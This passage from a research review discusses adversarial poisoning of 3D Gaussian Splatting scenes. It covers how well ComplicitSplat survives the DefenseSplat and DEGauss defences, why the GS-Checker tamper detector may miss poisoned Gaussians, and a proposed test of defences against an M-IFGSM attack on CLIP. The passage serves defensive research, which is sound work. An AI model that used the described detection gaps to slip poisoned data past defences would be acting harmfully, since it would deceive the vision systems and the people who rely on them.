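Using their own reimplementations, Hull and colleagues report that ComplicitSplat kept 93.9% of its effect against DefenseSplat and 97.5% against DEGauss.

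*GS-Checker* (2025) comes closer to finding a poisoned region in 3D. It looks for parts of a published scene that somebody has changed with an editing tool. It gives every Gaussian an extra value that indicates tampering, sets the initial values by a vote, and refines them by comparing the properties of different Gaussians. In the attack by Zeybey and colleagues, ordinary training produces the object and the background together, so the Gaussians may not show the differences that later editing leaves.

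None of these defences appears to have been tested on M-IFGSM in published work. A direct test of DefenseSplat would filter the 35 altered photographs of each object, rebuild the scene and use CLIP to classify the held-out views. CLIP's accuracy on those views would have to exceed 35.4%, its accuracy without a defence. The test would also need to filter the clean photographs, to measure how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.
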